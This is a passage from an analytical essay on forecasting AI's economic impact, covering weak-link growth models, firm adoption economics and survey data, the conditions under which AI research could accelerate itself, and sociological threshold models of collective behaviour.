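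The formula also shows how much automation very fast growth would require. If output rises tenfold over twenty years, it grows by only 12% a year. Growth averaging 20% a year over the same period would raise output 38-fold, so if automation were the only source of growth, machines would have to take over at least 97% of the work.

### Weak links across the economy

In their 2017 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. They draw on William Baumol's observation that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture, often shrink as a share of GDP, while slower ones expand. As food gets cheaper, people spend more of their income on services such as teaching and nursing, so growth comes to depend on whatever is essential but hard to improve.

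Charles Jones has since tried to put numbers on this. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary draft, model production as a set of tasks that all have to get done. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output of a single task is enough for unlimited output overall. Below 1, the scarcest tasks hold everything back, and Jones and Tonetti call them weak links. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of all costs, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

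(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so at σ = 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does all cognitive work, which they value at a third of GDP. GDP would rise by just under 20% at σ = 0.3, their preferred value, and by 50% at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.75, it would more than triple.

These gains are small partly because replaced workers stay idle in the calculation, whereas the accountant spent her saved hours on more clients. In a simplified economy where people do all the work, automating a third of it at σ = 0.3 would raise output by 78% if everyone moved freely to the remaining tasks. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on whether an office worker can become a nurse or an electrician.

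### When growth explodes

A one-off gain, however large, is different from growth that keeps accelerating. Jones and Tonetti simulate three long-run outcomes:

- A few per cent of tasks always need people. Output still rises a lot, but growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they put at 0.5% a year.
- Machines eventually do everything. Output then depends only on machines, which can make more machines. If a fifth of output goes into new machines and 5% of existing ones wear out each year, an economy whose machines produce 40% of their own value annually grows at 3%. When better technology doubles that to 80%, growth is 11%, and another doubling makes it 27%.
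- People's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never gets there. Growth may then either settle down or explode.

The last case has a critical value, much like *R* = 1 in an epidemic. Jones and Tonetti define a number Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds back on itself. In the long run, each 1% rise in total output pays for research and automation that raise output per person by Φ per cent. If the population grows at a rate *n*, output per person eventually grows at Φ*n*/(1 − Φ). When *n* is 1%, this rate is 1% a year if Φ is 0.5, 9% if it is 0.9 and 19% if it is 0.95, and growth has no limit if Φ is 1 or above.

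They estimate from the history of American private business that Φ is 0.95, which is close to the critical value. The estimate depends heavily on how fast tasks have been automated. To measure that, they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far each had been automated over the past century, a step they call heroic. They estimate that people's share of tasks has shrunk by about 1.7% a year, and by their approximate formula, 1.75% would be enough for runaway growth. If the true rate were half as high and nothing else changed, Φ would be about 0.57 and long-run growth only 1.3%.

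Even so, an economy this close to the critical value changes slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. The three outcomes look almost the same for the next 75 years, so a forecaster couldn't tell from growth data alone which one the economy was heading for.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate a break with the past, in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have. Φ is then 2.06, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Income can't actually be infinite, so the model must stop applying before that point. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are too early unless the economy catches up. It is better read as an estimate that growth takes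 about forty years to explode after such a break.

In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), an investor who blogs as Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the view that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. The post takes Jones's fastest scenario to imply 13%, a little above the figure in the March draft. Time horizons and similar measures can help settle the part of this disagreement that is about AI, but not the value of σ, which is a question about the economy. Harm may also come before the last weak link is automated. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that breaking one link can be enough to damage a whole chain, so someone could use an AI that excels only at programming to attack the financial system.

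### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) connects this kind of economics to the compute forecasts. In the model, investment in chips and research raises effective compute, which determines both the share of tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available. Their work adds to total economic output, part of which pays for more chips and research. The number of digital workers matters because an AI that can do a lawyer's job has little effect on the economy if there are only enough chips to run a few thousand copies.

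Users of GATE can change how easily AI and human work substitute for each other, limit energy, or add a resource, such as land, whose supply is fixed. They can also choose whether people whose tasks AI takes over all move to other tasks or all leave the labour force.

GATE assumes that a benevolent planner decides how much to invest, and in the standard version the planner knows exactly what each investment will achieve. Actual investors face uncertainty, which Epoch AI expects to reduce investment and slow automation, so GATE has an optional setting for it. The model also leaves out new kinds of tasks, shortages of training data and productivity growth from sources other than AI. It is more useful for finding out which assumptions change the predicted date than for predicting the date itself.

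Across these models, growth explodes if machines can eventually do every essential task, including research, and if no other necessary input stays fixed. A small set of tasks that only people can do is enough to prevent it, and so is a shortage of energy or land that better technology can't get around. (AI research has bottlenecks of its own, which matter for whether AI can speed up its own development.)

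### When a firm switches

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine becomes cheaper than a person. The two cost the same at that point, so the firm gains nothing at first and benefits later, as the machine improves faster than the person would have. Real firms also have to pay for new software, training and checking the machine's mistakes, so they should adopt AI once the saving exceeds these costs.

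Suppose a job costs $60,000 a year and a firm wants to recover the cost of switching to AI within two years. If switching costs $20,000, the firm adopts the AI when a year of its work costs less than $50,000. If switching costs $100,000, the AI's price has to fall below $10,000 a year. If switching costs $130,000, the firm won't adopt the AI even if it's free, because the firm can save at most $120,000 in two years.

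How fast AI spreads then depends on how much firms' break-even prices differ. Suppose the price of AI halves every year. If every firm's break-even price lies between $20,000 and $40,000, they all adopt within a year. If break-even prices range from $40 to $40,000, adoption takes ten years. The one-year burst happens because the price falls steadily and the firms have similar break-even prices. It would look like a tipping point even though no firm influenced any other, and a forecaster who knew the price trend and the firms' switching costs could have predicted it.

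The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen much faster than that. At the 5- to 13-fold yearly declines that Genewein and colleagues cite, the price would fall through even a thousandfold range of break-even prices in about three to four years. If AI spreads more slowly, its price is probably not the main obstacle.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a copy of the series by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share answering yes rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The share would reach 50% in autumn 2029 if it continued in a straight line, or at the end of 2028 if it followed a standard S-shaped curve.

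An earlier jump in the figures may not reflect a real burst of adoption. About 12% of companies with at least 250 employees reported using AI in September 2025, and about 30% did in February 2026. But the software developer Simon Willison, in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), found that the Bureau had changed its question in November 2025 from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, when an executive order led it to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". That change has made little difference so far, with 25.0% of firms reporting use by 1 November.

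Adoption also varies a lot between firms, as we would expect if switching costs vary too. By October about 41% of companies with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% of those with five to nine. In May the share was about 40% in the information sector and 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Businesses have predicted their own adoption fairly well over short periods. The Federal Reserve (2026) noted that over 20% expected to use AI in the first half of 2026, and by late June 21.7% did.

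However, a business counts as using AI even if it uses it very little. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, covers the winter of 2025–26. Among firms that used AI, 57% did so in three or fewer business functions, and two-thirds used it only to help people with tasks, not to replace them. Only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI. Large firms were more likely to use AI, so the 18% of firms that used it employed about 32% of workers.

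### Profits and finished software

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 80% said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit. The latter share was about the same as a year earlier, although the share using AI at scale had risen from 38 to 44%. Just 6% said AI had a significant effect and accounted for at least 5% of profit. In 2025, the share of respondents who predicted job cuts was about double the share who reported them a year later. Nearly nine in ten said their organisations regularly used AI, far above the Census figure, so the sample is not typical of American firms. Only about a fifth said operating costs had limited their use of AI, which supports the view that price is not the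 main obstacle for most.

The clearest evidence of weak links comes from software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when AI tools were less widespread. Adopting every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, multiplied the lines of code developers wrote by about 17. But commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, projects by 50%, and finished releases by only 30%.

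The bottleneck formula gives a 30% rise in releases if AI does about a quarter of the work of producing and releasing software almost instantly and leaves the rest unchanged. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, which corresponds to AI doing about 9% of the work. Newer tools have therefore eased the bottleneck, but people still have to review the code and decide what to ship. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, close to the value that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy.

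A lack of users may be another bottleneck. More new apps appeared in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps didn't rise in any of them. They couldn't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet. They also had no data on the software that companies write for their own use, where gains could be larger. McKinsey's survey gives some reason to expect larger gains there, since 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying a software product because AI agents could help them build it.

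Heavy use of AI doesn't guarantee a productivity gain either. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study in which less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, but only the experienced programmers became more productive. The study covers the period up to the end of 2024, before agents were common, so inexperienced programmers may benefit more now.

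### Whether AI can speed its own adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In their view, rapid progress in AI methods does little to speed up adoption, because organisations have to change how they work and people have to learn new habits. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and production around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because firms and regulators need evidence from actual use.

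The data from 2025 and 2026 mostly fit this account. But AI can help with its own adoption, whereas electric motors couldn't redesign a factory. AI agents can already write the software that connects them to a firm's records, and a more capable system could train staff or plan a reorganisation. An AI that works through the same email and documents as a human employee may require little reorganisation. New firms can also build themselves around AI and take customers from older firms that are slow to switch. If AI lowers the cost of switching as well as becoming cheaper, firms that would never have adopted it for a lower price alone may do so.

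This reply is convincing for office work and weaker elsewhere. An agent might connect a hospital's computer systems in an afternoon, but the hospital would still need months of results to know whether the AI was safe for patients. People also have to agree to a reorganisation that threatens their jobs.

If AI is already speeding up its own adoption, the share of firms using AI in the Census series should rise faster than an ordinary S-shaped curve, and recently it has, slightly. The share rose by 2.5 percentage points between mid-November and mid-April, and by 4.8 points in the next five and a half months. A standard S-shaped curve drawn through the endpoints of the first period would have reached 22.8% by early October, but the actual share was 24.6%. That 1.8-point difference is small for a series that once fell by 1.4 points between consecutive surveys, and better models or competition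 between firms could also explain it.

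## When AI research would begin to accelerate itself

AI can speed up its own development. AI companies already use their models to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods, so each model helps to build the next. This speedup will fade unless the feedback is strong enough to keep it growing. Economists have worked out that threshold and made a first attempt to measure the feedback, which makes this the most developed threshold model in AI forecasting.

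### Good's intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good made the basic argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed everyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design even better ones, and the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left humans far behind.

Machines can keep designing better machines without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first successor gains 10 points on some scale of ability, the next gains 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine improves on the one before, yet none gets more than 20 points ahead of the original.

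Shrinking gains are normal in research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep improving at the same rate. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others use it only for AI research done without human help. They ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, which is AI progress that speeds up even when human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed.

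Fully automating AI research doesn't guarantee that progress will accelerate. Progress could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than AI's ability to find them. It could also start to accelerate while people were still doing part of the work.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

The condition is about elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If 1% more fertiliser gives a farmer 0.3% more wheat, the elasticity is 0.3.

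In the basic model of Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms affect the pace of further improvement in two ways. Existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find, so raising algorithmic efficiency by 1% directly changes the amount of improvement per year by *d*%. It also makes AI models *m*% more capable, and each 1% of extra capability adds *n*% to the yearly improvement. Progress accelerates by itself if

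*d* + *m* × *n* > 1

The critical value is 1 because the growth rate is the yearly improvement divided by the level already reached. If the level rises by 1% and the yearly improvement by only 0.8%, the growth rate falls slightly. If the yearly improvement instead rises by 1.2%, the growth rate increases, so the level rises faster and the growth rate increases again.

If *d* is 0.4, *m* is 0.5 and *n* is 0.8, the total is 0.8. AI speeds up research, but progress still slows down unless the company adds people or chips. If AI becomes useful enough to double *n* to 1.6, the total rises to 1.2 and progress accelerates. The table shows the results if the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes eight months and the total stays constant.

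| Total elasticity | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 15 years | 50 years |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 28 months | 13 years |
| 1 | the same | 8 months | 6.7 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 2.3 months | 3.9 years |

Growth is exponential at exactly 1 and isn't dramatically faster just above 1, at least at first. Going from 1 to 1.2 makes a thousandfold gain in efficiency arrive less than three years earlier.

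Past studies of software and AI research have put the direct effect, *d*, below 1. Algorithms have improved steadily anyway because companies kept adding researchers and chips. Past the threshold, progress would no longer depend on adding more of either.

### How close the feedback is

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

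where the ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index and a unit of algorithmic progress is a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Effort includes researchers' labour, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. In Epoch AI's data, models gain about 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, and the economists assume that an equal increase in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. For AI research to accelerate itself, each ECI point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

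Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. If each point increases research effort by 15%, research effort roughly doubles as well, which is just enough for the next doubling of efficiency to take no longer than the last.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

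Nobody has measured how much a one-point rise in a model's score increases productivity, so the economists look at a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity, which is a compound gain of 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have required roughly a tenfold increase over the same 16 points.

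They conclude that the feedback is probably too weak to sustain an acceleration at present, but that it is getting stronger.

### How far the estimate can be trusted

Both numbers are rough enough that the estimate could be above the threshold. Estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold for small training runs to 10-fold for the whole process of building a model. If efficiency grows 10-fold a year while effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7% per point, below the estimated 9%. If efficiency triples while effort grows fivefold, the threshold rises to 23%.

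The fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, because it comes from engineers judging their own productivity, and they do only part of the work of research. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2 to 4% per point.

However, the 9% is also an average over more than a year, so the later gains could have been larger. If the first eight points had added 3% each, the other eight would have had to add about 15% each to reach a fourfold gain, which would put the latest models right at the threshold.

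In a note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They think the most uncertain link is from more capable models to faster algorithmic progress.

Company budgets offer another way to estimate that link. A company can get more AI research by running more copies of a model or by using a better model. Cunningham and colleagues cite 2023 data implying that one ECI point is worth roughly 15 to 30% more copies. If companies divide their money sensibly between people, experiments and AI labour, the effect of AI labour on total research effort is proportional to its share of research spending. A company would then reach the 15% threshold by spending half its research budget on running AI if the 30% figure is right, but would fall just short even with its whole budget if the 15% figure is right.

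No company has published the share of its research compute used for internal coding. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its share had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, but it could now be anywhere from a small fraction to nearly all of OpenAI's research compute.

The calculation also leaves out the revenue that better models bring in, which pays for more chips and data. A gain of 9% against a requirement of 15% puts the feedback at about 0.6 of the required strength. An extended version of the model adds the two effects together, so revenue could supply the missing 0.4. Most of the elasticities needed to check this are unknown, and the economists expect the revenue feedback to work more slowly because it runs through the wider economy.

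### If AI did all the research

Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek studied what would happen once AI could do research as well as people. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) explains how their model works. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. With the number of chips fixed, the yearly improvement in efficiency, *A*, is then proportional to

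*A*^(1 + λ − β)

Here λ measures how much extra researchers add, and is at most 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, because the extra researchers then more than make up for ideas becoming harder to find. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the total elasticity is 1.2, as in the last row of the table. With the two values swapped, it is 0.8.

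The ratio λ/β is the return to research, which Cunningham and colleagues put at about 1, so a fully automated laboratory would be almost exactly at the threshold if nothing else held it back. Earlier estimates are no more decisive. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated the return for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Much of the probability was above 1, but the range extended below it, and they had little confidence in the data on companies' research inputs or outputs. Daniel Eth and Davidson had found that past software progress would not have accelerated without additional feedback, such as AI doing the research.

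Ord points out that the model only lets AI researchers increase in number, although real AI researchers could also become smarter. The model may therefore understate how strong the feedback could get.

### Chips, data and other bottlenecks

Researchers need compute to test their ideas. According to one estimate, about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If AI gave a company ten times as many researchers but no extra chips, each researcher could run only a tenth as many experiments. The company would benefit only to the extent that better ideas and careful planning made up for having fewer experiments per researcher.

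Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far researchers can replace experiments from how companies responded when the relative prices of labour and compute changed, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

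There is also evidence that some algorithmic advances only help in larger training runs. The economists illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. If both start at 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling both raises it to 40,000, but doubling efficiency alone changes nothing. In that case, automated researchers could discover excellent algorithms and still have to wait for more data centres before capability improved. The wait could be long, since local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

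AI may also accelerate only some parts of research, in which case the slower parts limit overall progress. For example, if the code that runs calculations on a chip is already 50% efficient, AI can at most double its speed. Gains like these could push the feedback above the threshold for a while and then run out, producing a temporary acceleration instead of a lasting one.

The note for METR lists shortages of data, training compute and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out. It doesn't treat the evidence for any of them as overwhelming, and it says that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. That seems right, because the evidence makes these bottlenecks plausible but doesn't show how soon they would matter.

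### A reproduction number for research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reached a closely related condition by a different route. He asks whether a small improvement in AI leads to a larger or smaller one in the next generation, much as epidemiologists ask how many people each patient infects. His reproduction number is

*R* = χ*a*/σ

The gain, *a*, is how much a small rise in AI's research ability could increase research productivity. χ is the share of that gain that reaches the next model after testing, training and deployment. σ is how quickly further progress gets harder as ability rises. Small improvements grow from one generation to the next if *R* is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

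Suppose a step forward in AI could make research 3% more productive, but the company uses only half of its AI's good ideas. If research also gets 2% harder with each step, *R* is 0.5 × 3/2, or 0.75. If the company gets better at testing and adopting those ideas and uses 80% of them, *R* rises to 1.2. The company would then have crossed the threshold without a better model, so a forecaster who tracks only benchmark scores would miss the cause.

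More money or more researchers can speed up progress without changing *R*, because improvements arrive sooner but the remaining problems also get harder sooner. Fast progress is therefore not evidence that AI research has crossed the threshold.

Even a real crossing could be hard to see. Suppose a lucky discovery puts a laboratory slightly ahead of its expected path. Near the threshold, that lead grows at a yearly rate of roughly

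*v*σ(*R* − 1) / (1 + *v*σ*R*τ)

where *v* is the speed of progress and τ is the delay before an improvement makes research more productive. If *v*σ is 1 a year, *R* is 1.1 and the delay is half a year, the rate is 0.1/1.55, or 0.065 a year. The lead takes about 15 years to grow by a factor of *e*, or 2.7. If *R* were 0.9, the lead would shrink at a similar rate. After one year, a 1% lead would be 1.07% in one case and 0.93% in the other, and no existing benchmark could tell these apart.

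Faster research helps only up to a point, because it takes time to build each improvement into a new model. With the same *R* and the same half-year delay, the lead would take more than five years to grow 2.7-fold, however fast the research went. Shortening the delay would make the lead grow faster.

Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback, and in all of them progress gets harder as AI approaches a fixed limit for the current research paradigm, so *R* eventually falls below 1 again. He labelled the point halfway to the limit "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and the point 80% of the way there "ASI" (artificial superintelligence).

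| Gain, *a* | Does *R* exceed 1? | Years to "AGI" | Years to "ASI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | never | 21 | 74 |
| 3 | briefly | 13 | 25 |
| 6 | for a time | 8.4 | 11 |
| 15 | for a time | 4.5 | 5 |

These dates aren't forecasts, because Burtsev chose 24 years for the case without feedback to roughly match expert surveys, and nobody has measured the gain. But the simulations show that feedback can matter a great deal even below the threshold, since a gain of 0.5 brings the later milestone forward by 22 years.

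### Several laboratories at once

AI laboratories read the same papers, hire each other's staff and use some of the same tools, so an improvement at one can speed up research at the others.

Suppose each improvement at one of three laboratories leads to a further improvement 0.6 times as large at the same laboratory and 0.25 times as large at each of the other two. On its own, each laboratory has an *R* of 0.6, so its improvements would soon fade. Together, the three have an *R* of 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25, or 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1, so one unit of improvement produces 1.1 units in the next round, 1.21 in the round after that, and so on.

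Burtsev proved this for the case where improvements spread without delay. He had no data on how much laboratories gain from each other, so the result doesn't show that the industry is close to a joint crossing. But a measurement inside one company, such as the estimate based on Anthropic's models, could miss a joint crossing. Secrecy also weakens the feedback between companies, an effect that a single-company model leaves out.

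### How short the cycle can get

In the simplest equations, a total elasticity above 1 leads to infinite capability at a definite date. In the table of doublings, an elasticity of 1.2 would fit infinitely many doublings into just over five years. Most researchers take this to mean that these equations stop applying at some point. One likely reason, which Ord identifies, is that each cycle of improvement takes time.

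He calls this the generation time. A company has to find an improvement, build it into a model and put that model to work before the model can help find the next improvement. If a cycle can never take less than a month, there can be at most 12 in a year. Each cycle might bring a larger gain than the last, so growth could still be faster than exponential, but a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity.

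Capability can become infinite only if the generation time falls towards zero quickly enough. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into a year. But if they take 12 months, 6 months, 4 months, 3 months and so on, the total time grows without limit, and capability never becomes infinite, however much each generation adds.

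Real generation times vary widely. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, finding a better way to train it takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. Ord thinks the fastest cycles would soon run out of useful improvements if the rest of the process stayed the same. At an elasticity of 1.2, the twentieth doubling in the table would take about 17 days, and that would be hard to achieve if it depended on a training method that takes months to develop.

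He considers it plausible that progress would speed up as machines replaced people, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and then level off near some limit. A forecaster would see a temporary bend in the trend, followed by a new trend.

Measuring the elasticity therefore can't settle whether there will be an explosion. A value above 1 is evidence for an explosion, but the generation time may stop falling, and a value below 1 today may rise later. This is a problem for predictions of an infinite explosion, but less so for Cunningham and colleagues, whose condition describes only current conditions. It also matters less for forecasting when transformative AI will arrive, since transformative AI doesn't require infinite growth. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade's worth of progress each year.

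### Better research without broader ability

AI that gets rapidly better at AI research may not get better at everything else. Progress on algorithms is relatively easy to check, because a computer can measure whether a model trains faster or scores higher. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think progress is more likely to accelerate at first in easily checked tasks, including software and mathematics, than in work where success is harder to measure.

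Tom Reed makes a stronger version of this argument in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He argues that AI gets good at what it can practise. Programmers have left a vast record of their work online, but most other jobs have left only descriptions and advice. Learning from those is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. He doubts that simulations could fill the gap, because AI researchers in a closed data centre would have no way to check them against customers, voters or battlefields.

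Automated researchers might invent an AI that learns quickly from experience, then send it out to learn everything else. Reed answers that they would need a wide range of real problems to test whether such an AI worked. Cunningham and colleagues are more open to the possibility that a narrow system would discover methods that carry over to other fields.

Reed's premise of a sealed data centre is also too strict for today's AI companies, whose customers already use AI for a wide range of work. But if his argument is right, faster AI research inside the laboratories would transform the economy only as fast as businesses let AI practise on their real problems.

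### What the laboratories have measured

AI laboratories have published several measures of how much AI contributes to their research. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each merging about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. The company also compared Claude's choices of the next step in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 chose better half the time, and Mythos Preview chose better 64% of the time in April 2026. On problems with a clear score to improve, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours, but the models still often fail at complicated debugging.

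Measures of activity have risen much more than the pace of progress. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic implies that AI's help accounts for a factor of only about 1.7. Developers on GitHub likewise produced far more code but only modestly more finished software. The number of lines of code merged is therefore a poor guide to how much AI is accelerating AI research.

METR's figure can be compared with the 15% threshold if the pace of progress is a rough measure of research effort. A 1.7-fold gain over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 averages only about 3% per point. The whole gain would have had to come within fewer than four points to average 15%. This suggests that Anthropic is still below the threshold, unless AI's help has grown very suddenly or, because of diminishing returns, effort has grown more than progress.

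Forecasts made before these results mostly concerned different events. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. That could happen without self-sustaining acceleration if each successor were harder to build than the last.

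Cunningham and colleagues want companies to track the strength of the feedback so that forecasters can estimate when it will reach 1 by extrapolating the trend. For example, if each ECI point had added 5% to research productivity last year and 9% this year, a straight line would reach 15% in a year and a half. So far they have only one rough average, so they can't tell how fast the feedback is strengthening. Companies could supply the data by publishing how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI, and by testing how much more their teams achieve with each new model.

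## How many must join before the rest follow

AI research may accelerate because each model helps to build the next. Groups can also change abruptly because their members watch one another. A company may slow down only if its rivals do, and a researcher may sign a public letter only once enough colleagues have signed. Everyone can hold back for years and then move within days, even if hardly anyone has changed their mind. Sociologists have modeled this since the 1970s. More recently, researchers have found similar tipping points among AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks with some independence.

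### A crowd of a hundred people

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins, followed by the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

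If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the same window breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one person. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. A reporter would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as decent people watching a vandal, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

The general rule is short. If *r*(*t*) is the share of people taking part at step *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose thresholds are *x* or lower, then

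*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

and participation stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*.

Thresholds that follow a bell curve can produce an even sharper break. Granovetter kept the average threshold at 25 and varied the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the thresholds are. As the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six. Just past that value, it jumps to nearly 100. Because the slow change is in the spread of thresholds, someone who tracked only their average would see no change before the jump.

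Anyone who knew every threshold in a crowd could calculate the outcome exactly, but chance affects who is in the crowd. If 1% of a city's people have each threshold from 0 to 99, and crowds of 100 are drawn from it at random, about 37% of the crowds will contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so no riot starts. Another 14% will contain exactly one such person and nobody with a threshold of 1, so the riot ends with one rioter. Two cities with identical populations could therefore have very different histories. Friendships also affect the outcome. When Granovetter's team simulated crowds in which people paid more attention to friends than to strangers, the most common result for the evenly graded crowd was a single rioter.

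### Why participants are surprised too

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, gave a reason to distrust what people say when asked about their thresholds. In his model, each person publicly backs either the government or the opposition, weighing the rewards and punishments for taking that side against the discomfort of hiding a private opinion. The rewards for backing a side grow with its support. Someone who detests the government will therefore speak out once a few others have, while someone who mildly dislikes it waits for many more. Until enough others have spoken out, both declare their loyalty to the government.

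A government that most people privately oppose can look secure to everyone, including its opponents. People respond to how large the opposition seems, so a minor event that makes it seem slightly larger may lead the boldest private opponents to speak out. Their speaking out leads the next boldest to do the same, and so on.

Kuran collected evidence that revolutions had surprised leaders and intelligence services. In early 1917, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older men like him would not live to see Russia's revolution, and the tsar fell within weeks. In September 1977, the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, 16 months before he fled. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the Iranian revolution from exile, told close associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would survive. Kuran's later paper *Now out of Never* extends the argument to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people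 who hid their dislike of communist governments misled one another about the chances of an uprising.

These cases fit the theory, but Kuran chose them because they were surprises. They don't show how many equally unpopular governments stayed in power, or how often people predicted a revolution that never came. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) addresses part of that gap by simulating Kuran's model under different conditions to test what makes such cascades more or less likely. A simulation can show that the mechanism would produce rare revolutions, but not that it caused the historical ones.

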